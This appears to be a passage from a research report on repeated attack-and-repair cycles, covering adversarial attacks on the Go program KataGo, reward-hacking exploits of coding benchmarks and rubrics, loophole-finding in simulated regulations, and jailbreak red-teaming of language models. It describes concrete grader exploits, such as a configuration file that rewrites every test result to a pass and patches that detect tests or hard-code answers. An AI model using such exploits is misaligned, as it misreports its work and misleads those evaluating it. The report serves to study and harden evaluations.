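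Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, found that the search can also stall when some regret is unavoidable. Suppose two levels look identical to the mouse, but the cheese is behind the left door in one and the right door in the other, and the mouse gets only one try. No policy can bring the worst-case regret below 0.5. An adversary seeking the highest regret will keep choosing these levels, even if the mouse could cut its regret from 0.4 to zero on another level. Beukman and colleagues propose a refined objective that then reduces regret on the remaining levels, and their algorithm kept learning where the standard search had stalled. A repair cycle may therefore plateau because of how the attacker picks its tests, even if the model could still improve.

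### Small models and simulated judges

The true score in these experiments is true only by the experimenters' definition. Wolf and colleagues' judge is a learned model, and its scores can fail to match what people want. If the judge and a reward model both overrate long answers, a policy that pads its answers will raise both scores, and this will count as an improvement. A simulated judge also applies the same standard in every round, while human raters tire, disagree and change their minds.

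Knowing the true objective can help experimenters in ways that developers could not copy. In the maze games, for example, it allowed them to calculate regret exactly. In the PBRR experiments, they chose the network size and learning rate using comparisons that included runs of a policy trained on the true reward. Developers who had such a policy would not need to repair the reward.

The effect of scale is also uncertain. Larger reward models helped in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, but the policy stayed at 410 million parameters. A more capable policy might find exploits that this one could not, although they cite earlier work in which policy size did not change the general pattern of over-optimisation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect more capable systems to make better adversaries too, which would help the adversarial search keep up. Experiments that scale up only one side cannot show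 which effect is stronger.

Concealment is largely absent from these experiments. Nothing suggests that these small models could recognise a test and behave differently in it, as a larger language model might. A mouse that has learned to run to the corner will still go there when the cheese is elsewhere, whether or not anyone is testing it, so its failures are easy to count.

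## Nine rounds of attack and repair in Go

The agents in the maze and reward experiments were small, but researchers have also run the repair cycle on a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

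Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it ought to favour the defender. The best programs already play at a superhuman level. An attacker can only place a stone on a legal point or pass, while someone attacking a language model can type anything. Because Go is zero-sum, a program can become harder to exploit without playing worse in ordinary games. Every game has a clear winner, so the results don't depend on a judge's opinion.

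### A ring that the program misreads

The defender in these experiments is KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then tries out possible continuations. The visit count is the number of moves the search evaluates before KataGo plays (FAR.AI, *Beyond the Board*). More visits make KataGo stronger but slower. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the December 2023 version was already superhuman at 64 visits per move.

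Tony Wang and colleagues had earlier trained an attacker that beat a 2022 version of KataGo in 97% of games at 4,096 visits. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes how it wins. The attacker places a group of stones and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's stones form a ring, which the attacker then surrounds from outside. KataGo has many chances to save its stones, usually by capturing the group in the middle, but it keeps predicting a high chance of winning and leaves the ring undefended until the attacker captures all of it.

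This "cyclic" attacker otherwise plays poorly and loses to human amateurs, who can also copy its trick and easily learn to defend against it. Extra search helps KataGo surprisingly little, since it still lost 72% of games at ten million visits. KataGo's developer, David Wu, argued in a comment on the LessWrong post *Go has been un-solved* that the ring itself causes the error. In many positions, KataGo judges the board correctly once someone edits the board to break the ring, even if the group in the middle is still surrounded.

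### Three definitions of robustness

Nobody expects a Go program to win every game, so Tseng and colleagues had to define robustness. Their first definition, human robustness, compares the program with a person of ordinary skill. An all-knowing observer picks moments at which this person takes over from the program. The program is human-robust if the observer can find no moments at which the person, without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately do substantially better.

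Training-compute robustness is the attack cost C(*m*, *q*) from the section on measurement, counted in training compute and limited to attackers that use no more compute per move than the defender. An attacker could always repeat the defender's training and win half the games, so reaching a 50% win rate never takes more training compute than the defender used. Attackers should need close to that much to reach the same win rate against a robust program.

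Inference-compute robustness is how quickly the defender's results against an attacker improve as the defender searches more. This is compared with how quickly they improve against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If the defender needs to add much more search to beat the attacker than to beat its copy, it has a weakness that searching more does not easily fix.

### Repairs by hand

Wu began repairing KataGo in December 2022. KataGo learns by playing games against itself, and he started 0.08% of them from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. As online players found other kinds of ring, he added positions based on those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

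The repaired program never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained the attacker further against it, using 8% of the compute that had gone into the defence, and the attacker's win rate rose from 0% to 92%. They do not state KataGo's visit count for the 92% figure. Their detailed results, which include two earlier measurements by Wang's group, show lower win rates at high visit counts.

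| KataGo version | Time with repairs | New cyclic attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | none | 97% | not reported |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 47% | not reported |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 75% | 56% |

Between the last two versions, Wu added positions from the attacks on the December version. This cut the December attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits from 65% to 3%, but a new attacker won 75% of games against the May version. The weakness was there before the repair, since the new attacker also beat the December version at 65,536 visits in 35% of games, more than the December attacker's 27%. The earlier attacker had missed it, so the new attacker's success doesn't mean the repair made KataGo weaker.

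Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that didn't use a ring. In this "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, then needs to take one back but can't, because doing so would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. The attacker arranges the board so that the delay brings one of the attacker's dead groups back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input marking the moves it forbids. The attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits after using 6% as much compute as KataGo, though it did much worse when KataGo searched more.

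The repairs probably did not create this weakness either. Wu found that older versions of KataGo misjudged the same positions, although the gift attacker never beat the 2022 version. The attacker seems to have learned to steer one particular version into those positions. After Wu added the attacker's positions to the training games, the attacker won none of 200 games against the May 2024 version at 512 visits.

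### Nine automated rounds

Tseng and colleagues then automated the cycle and gave attacks a much larger share of the training. They started with the unrepaired 2022 version of KataGo, v₀, and the original cyclic attacker, a₀. Each round *n* had two steps:

1. A new defender, v*ₙ*, started as a copy of the previous defender and trained against a frozen copy of the previous attacker. It played 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself. Training stopped when its win rate against the attacker levelled off.
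2. A new attacker, a*ₙ*, started as a copy of the previous attacker and trained against a frozen copy of the new defender. Training stopped when the attacker won most games at a chosen visit count or reached a compute limit.

The attacker could run the defender's network on any position but could not see its parameters. It first played a defender that searched very little, and the defender's visit count doubled when the attacker's win rate passed a threshold. No defender trained against the final attacker, a₉, so its games against v₉ test whether the defender could withstand a new attacker after nine repairs.

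Attack games made up 18% of the defender's games but about 10% of its training examples, because it learns from both sides' moves when it plays itself but only from its own moves against an attacker. The 18% share was a compromise, since in pilot runs a much larger share often weakened ordinary play and a much smaller one slowed the repair. The repair still weakened ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, v₉ lost 66% of games to the original KataGo, though it was still clearly superhuman.

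The published cross-round table covers every defender and every attacker at several visit counts. With at least 16 visits, each defender usually beats the attacker it trained against and all earlier ones. The defenders did not cycle back to old weaknesses, likely because their training data still contained games from every earlier round. Tseng and colleagues had not planned this, but in theory, retaining earlier games like this prevents cycling.

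Each attacker also tends to beat the defenders from earlier rounds. Attacker a₉ beats all of them, even at high visit counts, which suggests that it exploits an original weakness that none of the nine repairs removed.

The cycle made steady progress against known attacks but left the defender badly exposed to the next one. On the diagonal of the table, where each attacker meets the defender it trained against, a₅, a₆ and a₈ did poorly once the defender had 16 or more visits. Someone who stopped early could have mistaken this for the beginning of convergence, but a₉ beat those same defenders, so the earlier attackers had probably settled on bad strategies or trained too briefly. Against v₉ itself, a₉ won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

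### Fresh attackers and the cost of an attack

Because a₉ had developed alongside the defenders, Tseng and colleagues also trained two attackers against v₉ without giving them access to the intermediate defenders. The "atari" attacker leaves many of its own stones in atari, meaning the opponent can capture them on the next move. It started from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet discovered the cyclic attack. The "stalling" attacker, which passes on its first few moves, started from the finished cyclic attacker. Both learned new versions of the ring.

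| Attacker against v₉ | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 visits | Total compute, as a share of v₉'s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 81% | 4% | under 5% |
| Stalling | 91% | 5% | 9% |
| a₉ | not reported | 59% | 26% |

The repairs made v₉ harder to beat when it searched a lot. The original attacker won 97% of games against the unrepaired program at 4,096 visits, after 2,223 GPU-days of training (a GPU-day is one V100 processor running for a day). The only attacker known to win most games against v₉ at that level is a₉. Training a₉ and its predecessors took 7,337 GPU-days. This suggests that the compute needed for a successful attack roughly tripled, but much of a₉'s training was spent on intermediate defenders, and a more direct route could take less.

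At low visit counts, the repairs did not increase the compute needed for a successful attack. The atari attacker was winning over 60% of games at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days, fewer than the original attacker needed to learn to beat the unrepaired program. The figure of under 5% also depends on what counts as the defender's compute. Most of v₉'s 28,296 GPU-days went into KataGo's original training. The nine repairs, and the attackers trained for them after a₀, took about 4,400. The atari attacker's 1,401 GPU-days are nearly a third of that, so the attacker still used less compute, but by a smaller margin.

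v₉ may still be vulnerable to low-compute attacks at 4,096 visits, even though both fresh attackers failed there. Both had stopped improving, but the original attacker had also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked at high visit counts. Two attackers are also a small sample. Outside Go, *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defences against attackers with 432 different training settings and found that the best settings for attacking one defence often failed against another. It then evaluated each agent against more than 2,000 trained attackers.

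Another measure of an attack's difficulty is how many attempts a person needs to copy it. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's co-authors, tried to copy the computer's attacks on the December 2023 version without assistance during play. The attack designed for that version took him more than 20 attempts at 512 visits, but the one designed for the May 2024 version worked on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits. How hard a repaired program is to beat therefore depends heavily on which attack someone knows.

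None of the defended programs was human-robust, since an amateur could almost always have avoided the mistakes that lost them games. None had strong inference-compute robustness either, because each had to add more search to beat its strongest attacker than to beat a copy of itself.

### Why the repairs did not generalise

One possible explanation is that the attacks were too similar. All nine attackers used rings, and each began as a copy of the one before. A comment on *Beyond the Board* points out that cyclic positions can differ in the size of the ring, whether the group inside it can survive, and many other ways. It adds that training does little to push an attacker toward a second kind of ring once one works. Even ten such features with two values each would give 1,024 kinds of ring.

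Over the nine rounds, training the attackers also took about 18 times as much compute as training the defenders (5,114 GPU-days against 282). In the fourth round, the attacker took 1,195 GPU-days and the defender 8. To save compute, Tseng and colleagues stopped training several later attackers while their opponents were still weak. For example, a₆ and a₈ never trained against a defender with more than 16 visits. Tseng and colleagues doubt whether the next defenders learned much from training against these attackers.

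The most important problem seems to be that KataGo learned too little from each attack. New attackers beat v₉ with more rings, but they would have needed something other than a ring if KataGo had only lacked experience of other families of attack. To a person, the differences between these rings are minor, and someone who can beat one can almost certainly beat them all. KataGo seems to learn them separately, which makes the other two problems much worse. At the experiment's average of about 600 GPU-days per round, covering 1,024 kinds of ring one at a time would take over 600,000 GPU-days, nearly 30 times the compute used to train the original program.

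It is less clear why KataGo learns this way. Its network is convolutional, which means it processes small neighbouring patches of the board and combines the results. Wu suggested that it had learned a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large rings. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program based on a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The original attacker won only 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. But after further training against the new program, the attacker won 78% even at 65,536 visits.

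The new program made the same kind of mistake as KataGo. In one position on a small board, Black was winning, but the program put White's chance of winning at 79.9%. Changing one stone to break the ring lowered that estimate to 1.7%, which was about right. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that the mistake comes from self-play, in which a program plays only against an opponent with the same blind spots. They have not tested this directly, and a much deeper transformer might still avoid the problem.

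Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. In 720 games from 24 openings that already contained a ring, the original cyclic attacker beat a purely convolutional network 70.44% of the time and the mixed network 23.91% of the time. The mixed network is better at reading rings, but Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against it. The pure transformer had also looked safe against the original attacker until Tseng and colleagues trained that attacker further, so the two results do not conflict.

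### Remedies that remain untested

Tseng and colleagues propose reducing the computation needed to find attacks, so that a defender can train against many more of them. One option is the relaxed adversarial training described at the start of this report. Another is latent adversarial training, which disturbs the network's internal signals instead of searching for a sequence of moves that would produce the same error. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes another method, MADRID, which needs no trained attacker and looks for diverse situations in which an agent fails. MADRID would help make the attacks more varied as well as less computationally demanding to find.

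In the published version of the paper, Tseng and colleagues also suggest improving what the defender learns from each attack, so that a few examples of rings would protect it against the rest. They do not offer a method, but if the diagnosis above is right, this would help more than reducing the compute needed for attacks. Other options are to train against a varied population of opponents, as in the double oracle method, or to keep updating the defender while attackers are still learning to exploit it.

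As of October 2026, no one appears to have published an attempt to use any of these remedies against the cyclic attack in Go. Ju and colleagues' network is the closest follow-up, which changes the architecture without adding rounds of attack and repair.

### Losing a game and having the wrong goal

KataGo's training objective rewards winning, which is what its designers want. When KataGo loses a ring, it appears to be aiming to win but misjudging the position. In Mikulik's terms, this is mainly a failure of capability. The attackers' win rates fall, though slowly, as KataGo searches more. This supports the capability interpretation, because more search should not help a program win if it is competently pursuing some other goal.

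The experiment is therefore indirect evidence about learned objectives. It shows that a network can train on many examples of a failure, stop making that exact mistake and still not learn the simple idea that would prevent the others. The same could happen when developers use examples to correct a wrong goal, although a few varied levels were enough to correct the goal in CoinRun. The tests also differed, since the CoinRun agents faced new random levels, while KataGo faced opponents that had practised against it for hundreds of GPU-days.

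Tseng and colleagues argue that if robustness is this hard in Go, it will probably be harder in open-ended tasks. Their attackers could practise without limit against a frozen copy of the defender. The argument is plausible for systems whose attackers have similar access, but developers who restrict access to a model or keep changing it would make attacks harder.

One fault in a training objective appeared on the attackers' side. While training the gift attacker, Tseng and colleagues stopped any game that reached 900 moves on a full-sized board and scored the unfinished position. The attacker learned to prolong games until they reached this limit, and the researchers worried that it would stall whenever the provisional score favoured it. They first counted such games as losses with a score of −1, which reduced the share of games reaching the limit from 59% to 22%. But a heavy defeat could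 score as low as −1.35, so an attacker facing one could still do better by stalling. They then lowered the score for reaching the limit to −1.6, worse than any ordinary defeat, and the stalling stopped completely.

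## Repairing graders and rules against a model that exploits them

KataGo's reward was already correct, so the repairs changed only the games it trained on. With language models, the reward itself is often flawed. A test suite may accept broken code, a rubric may give full marks to an empty answer, or a written rule may leave a loophole. Developers then rewrite the test, rubric or rule, and a model searches the new version for remaining flaws. Unlike the reward models that Wolf and colleagues retrained on preferences, these graders are text or code that developers can read and edit directly.

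### One exploit, repaired and attacked again

SWE-bench is a widely used benchmark in which AI agents fix reported bugs in real software. The evaluator applies an agent's changes to a copy of the program, restores the official test files, runs the tests and reads the results. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* describes how an agent can get full marks without fixing anything. The agent adds a nine-line configuration file that the testing software loads automatically and that changes every reported result to a pass. The evaluator restores only the official test files, so the added file stays in place. The same method works on almost every task.

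If the developers delete that file before each run, the exploit stops working. But the agent's code still runs in the same container as the tests, and the evaluator still accepts whatever the container reports. An attacker can therefore switch to another file that loads automatically, or tamper with the testing software itself.

Deleting the file is a symptom repair, because it blocks only the form of the exploit that someone found. A mechanism repair removes what made the exploit possible, in this case by recording the test results somewhere the agent's code cannot reach. This blocks all exploits that falsify the results, including ones nobody has thought of, but an agent could still pass with bad code if the tests are weak.

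### Which benchmarks three rounds secured

BenchJack, the attacking system in the same paper, is a coding agent that looks for exploits like this one. It reads a benchmark's code, finds where the grader handles anything the tested agent controls, checks those places for eight known kinds of flaw, and writes an exploit. The exploit may use only information and actions available to a model in a real evaluation. On nine of ten popular benchmarks, BenchJack got near-perfect scores without solving any tasks.

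A second coding agent then patched each benchmark. Nearly all the original exploits stopped working, but only four patches more than halved the success of a new attack. SWE-bench Verified (a checked subset of SWE-bench) and Terminal-Bench (which tests work on a computer's command line) were among the benchmarks that remained easy to exploit.

The four benchmarks that had responded well went through three rounds of repair and renewed attack. BenchJack's success rate fell to zero on WebArena, which tests web browsing, and OSWorld, which tests desktop software use. It fell below 10% on AgentBench, a mixed collection of tasks, and SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks. According to the paper, the benchmarks that held up keep the agent well isolated from the grader, score by fixed rules, and read the agent's output in a strict format.

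This explanation is plausible, but it fits the four benchmarks only loosely. The paper lists poor isolation as a major flaw in SWE-bench Pro, and WebArena uses a language model for part of its grading. These four were also chosen because the first repair had worked on them, so their later success is weak evidence of what three rounds would do for a typical benchmark. A rate of zero means only that BenchJack found no exploit. The attacker and the defender both ran on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so they may have overlooked the same flaws.

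Terminal-Bench is a better test of whether isolation matters. BenchJack could still exploit it after a code patch, and the BenchJack paper lists poor isolation as its major flaw. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* first separated the verifier from the agent's workspace and then ran rounds of attack and repair. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* reports that this reduced the attack success of Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model than most attackers in these studies, from 69.9% to 12.1%. The two experiments used different attackers and repair loops, so isolation may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result suggests that changing a benchmark's design can make it repairable when patching alone has failed.

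Repairs made for one task can also be reused in others. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) describes a loop with three models: a hacker that attacks the verifier, a fixer that patches it, and a solver that checks whether an honest solution still passes. All three were Gemini 3 Flash. The repaired verifiers then faced attacks from the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could not see their code. The paper found that letting the hacker read the verifier's code and the fixer reuse defences from other tasks made up for the hacker being a weaker model.

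### Weak tests that survive a repair

Isolation does not help when the tests accept wrong answers. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* looked for such tests in 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. For each task, an attacking model wrote up to three patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug. A patch counted as an exploit only if it passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference fix on the same inputs. One exploit checked whether a particular test was running and behaved correctly only then.

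The result depended heavily on the attacker. Claude Sonnet 4 found exploits for 22.4% of the tasks, while the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, with the same instructions, found them for 57.8% on average over three runs. Some of the patches counted as exploits may be valid alternatives to the reference fix. Counting only patches that behaved differently from the reference fix on a case described in the bug report lowers the rates to 8.2% and 21.8%, but Sonnet 5.5 still finds exploits for more than twice as many tasks. Repairing a grader until Sonnet 4 finds no more exploits could therefore leave many that Sonnet 5.5 can find.

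The audit also used a language model to write new tests for eight of the exploitable tasks, in an attempt to repair them. In the run that gives the cleanest comparison, a judge model classified seven of the eight as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. Many of the tests failed on the reference fix. After those were discarded, there was still a less obvious error, in which tests passed on both the reference fix and the exploit and so did not block the exploit. The paper's first version had relied on the judge model and reported nine of eleven tasks repaired.

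Human engineers left exploits behind too. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks before they released a second version. Sonnet 5.5 then attacked a sample of 100 tasks from that version, once from the agent's usual view and once after reading the tests. It found confirmed exploits for 23 of them. In one, a program meant to rewrite search queries contained only a table of the 16 queries in the tests. In another, a security option rejected only the two dangerous inputs in the tests. The audit gives no matching figure for the original version, so the 23% does not show how much the engineers' work helped.

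This result is compatible with BenchJack's success rate of under 10% on the repaired SWE-bench Pro. BenchJack looks for an exploit that works across as much of a benchmark as possible, while the audit attacked one task at a time. Most of the flaws BenchJack recorded affected either a single task or every task. Developers can close a flaw that affects every task with one change to the shared evaluator, but they have to fix weak tests separately in each task.

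The audit has since produced working tests for all 23 tasks. Each test passes on the reference fix and fails on the exploit it targets, which is much better evidence than a judge's opinion. But like BenchJack's check on its original exploits, which nearly every patch passed, these tests do not show how many tasks would resist a new attack.

### Rubrics that keep losing to new exploits

Rubrics for open-ended answers are harder to check because there is no reference fix to run. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, the rubric-repair study from the start of this report, uses an honest answer for comparison. An adversary that can read the rubric looks for the least helpful answer that still earns a high score, and this answer is the exploit. To produce the honest answer, the same model attempts the task with no access to the rubric. If the honest answer doesn't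 outscore the exploit by at least 0.20 points, where 1 is a full score, the rubric is sent for repair. A proposed criterion is kept only if it separates the two answers, either by rewarding something found only in the honest answer or by penalising something found only in the exploit.

In one example, the original criterion gave credit for mentioning why a missed dislocation of the collarbone matters. The new criterion required the answer to report that about 30% of such dislocations press on structures in the chest. The exploit did not include this fact, so it lost the points. But the next exploit could include it and remain useless in every other way, which may partly explain why the adversary beat the repaired rubric in 247 of 293 cases. The study allowed only two rounds of repair per case, so we don't know whether a third attack would have failed.

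On tasks where the adversary had beaten the original rubric, the exploit's average lead over the honest answer fell from 0.43 points to 0.01 after repair. The honest answer won on 33% of these tasks, up from 0.1%, but reached the 0.20 margin on only 22%.

These figures probably overstate the improvement somewhat. A task entered repair because an exploit had just won, and the study adopted a rewrite only if a new exploit did less well against it. If an attack's success depends partly on luck, this selection would produce an apparent improvement even if the rewrites did nothing. Attacking the unrepaired rubrics a second time would show how much of the drop is due to luck. Luck is unlikely to explain most of a drop this large, but it could matter for the many tasks where the two answers ended up nearly tied.

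The repairs also suited some faults better than others. About four fifths of the accepted criteria in the main medical run required specific content. Such criteria work against vague wording, the most common fault in the medical runs, but do less about wrong or unsafe statements that no criterion penalises. Those statements accounted for a third of all exploits across the study's medical, legal, financial and scientific tasks.

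The study also made broader repairs by rewriting the instructions for the model that writes the rubrics. After seventeen versions, a memo on known exploits told that model to avoid verbs such as "mentions" and "discusses" and to require claims that a judge could check as true or false. This is closer to a mechanism repair because it applies to future rubrics.

### Does the search for loopholes ever settle?

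*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* claims that finding and patching loopholes does not reach a stable state. It introduces SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two come from real regulations, with later amendments removed so that the researchers can check whether a model rediscovers the loopholes those amendments closed. Another 20 contain planted loopholes, and the remaining 20 move those loopholes into invented worlds.

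In each iteration, a model writes several plans for scoring well under the rules. A second model, acting as a simulator, translates each plan into actions, works out the consequences and calculates a score. Whenever a plan exploits a loophole, a new rule against it joins the instructions for the next iteration. Training then adjusts the first model according to the reward

*R* = η + *q*.

A plan that breaks an added rule or is malformed gets no reward. For any other plan, η is 1 if the plan's score beats the best so far and 0.5 otherwise, and *q* is between 0 and 1, depending on how the plan ranks within its batch.

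The trained model also found loopholes outside the simulation, in the real regulations. These matched 61% of the removed amendments, although the model's instructions never asked it to look for loopholes. Multiplying the penalties by 20 delayed its first success, but it still found most of the loopholes.

The researchers ran 100 iterations instead of the usual ten on five of the real rule systems, and these longer runs are the main evidence that the process does not settle.

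| Rule system | Loopholes found | Iteration with the best score | Pass rate in the last iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 0 | 17% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 1 | 0% |

The total number of loopholes kept growing throughout, but a cumulative count can never fall. If a model found 30 loopholes in the first ten iterations and one in the last ten, the total would still rise even though the search was nearly exhausted. To show that the process does not settle, the researchers would need the number of new loopholes per iteration, and how much each was worth, for the same amount of searching. The best scores came in the first half of every run, which suggests that later loopholes were worth less.

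The reward also encourages the model to keep searching. It includes a bonus for beating the previous best score, and old strategies receive no reward once a rule forbids them. Because *q* compares plans only with others in the same batch, the best permitted plan receives a high reward even when all the plans in the batch score poorly. This incentive to search lasts as long as any permitted plan remains, so the model's continued searching is weak evidence of how it would behave under a reward without these features.

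The final pass rates further complicate the claim. If a pass means that a plan complied with the added rules, as the reward formula suggests, no plan in four of the five systems earned any reward in the last iteration. The rules might have closed every loophole the model could still find, or they might have become so restrictive that honest plans failed too. A solver like the one in the hacker-fixer loop could show which happened by checking whether an honest plan still passed. The figures are also noisy because the main experiments used only six plans per iteration, so a 17% pass rate would mean one success.

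The most convincing evidence for the claim comes from the plans the model wrote. Many of the added rules repaired only symptoms. In the drug-patent and credit-card systems, the model's later plans used the same underlying exploit, reworded to fit the rules. The added rules also left the original rewards in place. In the airline system, for example, every dollar saved still earned a point, no matter how many ways of saving money the rules banned.

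The experiment therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the paper draws. Adding one rule per exploit without changing the incentive still left loopholes after 100 iterations. The experiment does not show what would happen if the repairs changed the payoffs or targeted the mechanisms. The paper recommends repairs that target mechanisms but does not test whether they would make the process converge.

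### Why the results differ

| Study | Isolation of the grader | Scoring | Scope of a repair | Attacker | Result of a new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BenchJack, four better-designed benchmarks | mostly strong | mostly fixed rules | whole benchmark | prompted agent that reads the code | 0% on two, under 10% on two |
| BenchJack, other six | often weak | mixed | whole benchmark, code only | same | at least half the original success rate |
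| Code audit, repaired SWE-bench Pro | not tested | fixed tests | one task | prompted model, two attempts | 23 of 100 tasks exploitable |
| Rubric repair | grader separate from the answer | language-model judge | mostly one rubric | prompted model that reads the rubric | honest answer ahead on 33% |
| SocioHack | simulator hidden from the model | language-model simulator | one exploit | model trained against the rules | new loopholes over 100 iterations |

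The last column mixes different measures, so it cannot be used to rank the studies. The other columns suggest why some repairs lasted longer. When the grader is well isolated, an attacker can exploit it only through the answer, which leaves fewer routes to close. But isolation does not improve the grading criteria, and both the rubric study and SocioHack had repeated exploits even though the attacker could not tamper with the grader.

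Deterministic scoring always gives the same output the same score. This removes exploits that depend on persuading a judge and makes repairs easier to verify. But a fixed test can be consistently wrong, as with the table of 16 search queries, which would pass its tests every time.

The scope of a repair seems to matter most when many exploits share a cause. Moving the record of test results out of the agent's reach can block thousands of exploits at once, whereas banning one airline ticketing trick leaves the others available. In the elimination argument from the theory section, the first repair removes more wrong candidates than the second. On open-ended tasks, exploits often have no single cause to remove, and a broad rule may also reject good answers.

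Attackers differ in strength as well as in what they can see. SocioHack's attacker is the only one in the table whose parameters changed as it searched. When the same model saw the growing list of rules but did not train, it found loopholes matching only 43% of the removed amendments. A grader that withstands a prompted attacker may therefore still be exploited by a model in training. This matters more for graders that developers repair in order to train models on them than for benchmarks that only measure finished models.

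These factors mostly changed together from one study to the next, except in the audit's comparison of two attackers. Giving the same attacker the same tasks, with and without isolation and with narrow or broad repairs, would show how much isolation and the breadth of repairs each contribute.

### A sounder grader and a better learned objective

A repaired grader no longer rewards the exploit, but a model trained with that grader may still learn the wrong goal. The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal even though its reward was correct.

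*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* shows that bad graders affect the data models learn from. It checked 873 recorded solutions that had passed their tests, all from the data behind an open coding agent. Model reviewers judged 6.9% of them to be wrong fixes. One wrong fix detected the random numbers used in the tests and looked up the answers in a table. The audit makes no claim about how much such examples harm a model, but it cites one preregistered experiment on training with leaky tests, which found a difference of 0.20 points on held-out problems.

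Only the rubric study measured whether a model trained on the repaired graders got closer to the intended objective. The study trained a 9-billion-parameter model on the generated tasks and then tested it on 525 medical tasks with physician-written rubrics. The training did not use these rubrics, so a model that had only learned to exploit the generated rubrics should not have gained much on these tasks.

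| Training | Score on the physicians' rubrics |
|---|---|
| None | 0.329 |
| Generated tasks and rubrics, fixed instructions | 0.424 |
| Instructions rewritten during training | 0.506 |
| Rewritten instructions plus adversary and repairs | 0.533 |

The repeated rounds of attack and repair raised the score from 0.506 to 0.533. The paper cites this gain as support for repairing each rubric repeatedly instead of checking it once. However, the version that scored 0.506 had no adversary, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the first repair from that of later ones. Each score also comes from a single training run, so chance could account for part of this small gain.

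Rewriting the general instructions added 8.2 points, three times as much as the adversary did. This fits the idea that broad repairs help more than narrow ones. But the new instructions also changed which tasks the model practised, and better practice may explain some of the gain.

Some of the improvement carried over to other fields. A 27-billion-parameter model trained with the full method on medical tasks gained 6.6 points on legal and financial tasks, compared with 1.2 points for a model trained with fixed instructions. This is encouraging, but the higher score could come from greater ability as well as from a better objective. The study also did not use an attacker to search for questions that would make the trained model give empty or unsafe answers.

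Training with a repaired rubric can make a model worse at ordinary questions when the model cannot look up facts, even if the rubric is harder to exploit. Without search tools, the full method raised the 9-billion-parameter model's score on difficult medical tasks from 0.193 to 0.316 but lowered its score on typical ones from 0.579 to 0.531. The paper suggests that the repaired rubrics required facts the model had to recall from memory.

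SocioHack suggests that developers who use the model they are training as the attacker may also be teaching it to find loopholes while they improve the grader. After training only on the real regulations, with new rules closing loopholes along the way, the model also found loopholes in the planted and invented systems. The best saved version found over 15 percentage points more of them than models trained directly on those systems. The prompts asked for high scores, so this shows a transferable skill, but not necessarily a goal the model would pursue unprompted.

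## Rounds of attack and safety training in language models

When a language model answers a request it should refuse, developers often repair it by training it on the requests it got wrong. A second language model, the attacker, can supply these requests. It takes a plain request that the first model, the defender, already refuses, such as one for help with a crime, and rewrites it to try to get an answer. A judge, usually a third model, decides whether the answer is harmful. Developers then train the defender on the successful rewrites or use the judge's verdict as its reward, and the attacker looks for rewrites that work against the retrained defender. A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to break its own safety rules. A prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or other material that the model reads while working for another person.

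The attacker and defender can train in turns or together. In alternating rounds, the attacker trains against a frozen defender, and the defender then trains on what the attacker found. In joint training, both models update in the same run, so each always faces a recent version of the other. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that alternation is inefficient and potentially unstable. The simple games in the theory section give no reason to expect joint training to be more stable, since taking turns worked better than moving simultaneously in the game *xy*.

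Early versions of the loop were simpler. In 2022, Ziegler and colleagues at the nonprofit Redwood Research trained a classifier to block story continuations in which someone gets hurt, and contractors searched for injuries it missed. Training the classifier on these examples roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find another, from 13 to 26 minutes with a search tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without one. MART, which Ge, Zhou and colleagues described in 2023, used an attacker model instead of contractors, and the target model's rate of unsafe answers fell by up to 84.7% over four rounds.

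### The cost of keeping up with an attacker

The Redwood study measured the effort needed for an attack in minutes of human work. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) measured it in computing power and varied how much the attacker and the defender used. Most of their models were classifiers for tasks such as recognising spam, with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters. The attacks added a short string of tokens (words or word fragments) to the end of a text. The main attack used the model's gradients to choose a string that changed the model's answer. In each round of repair, the model trained on 1,000 examples.

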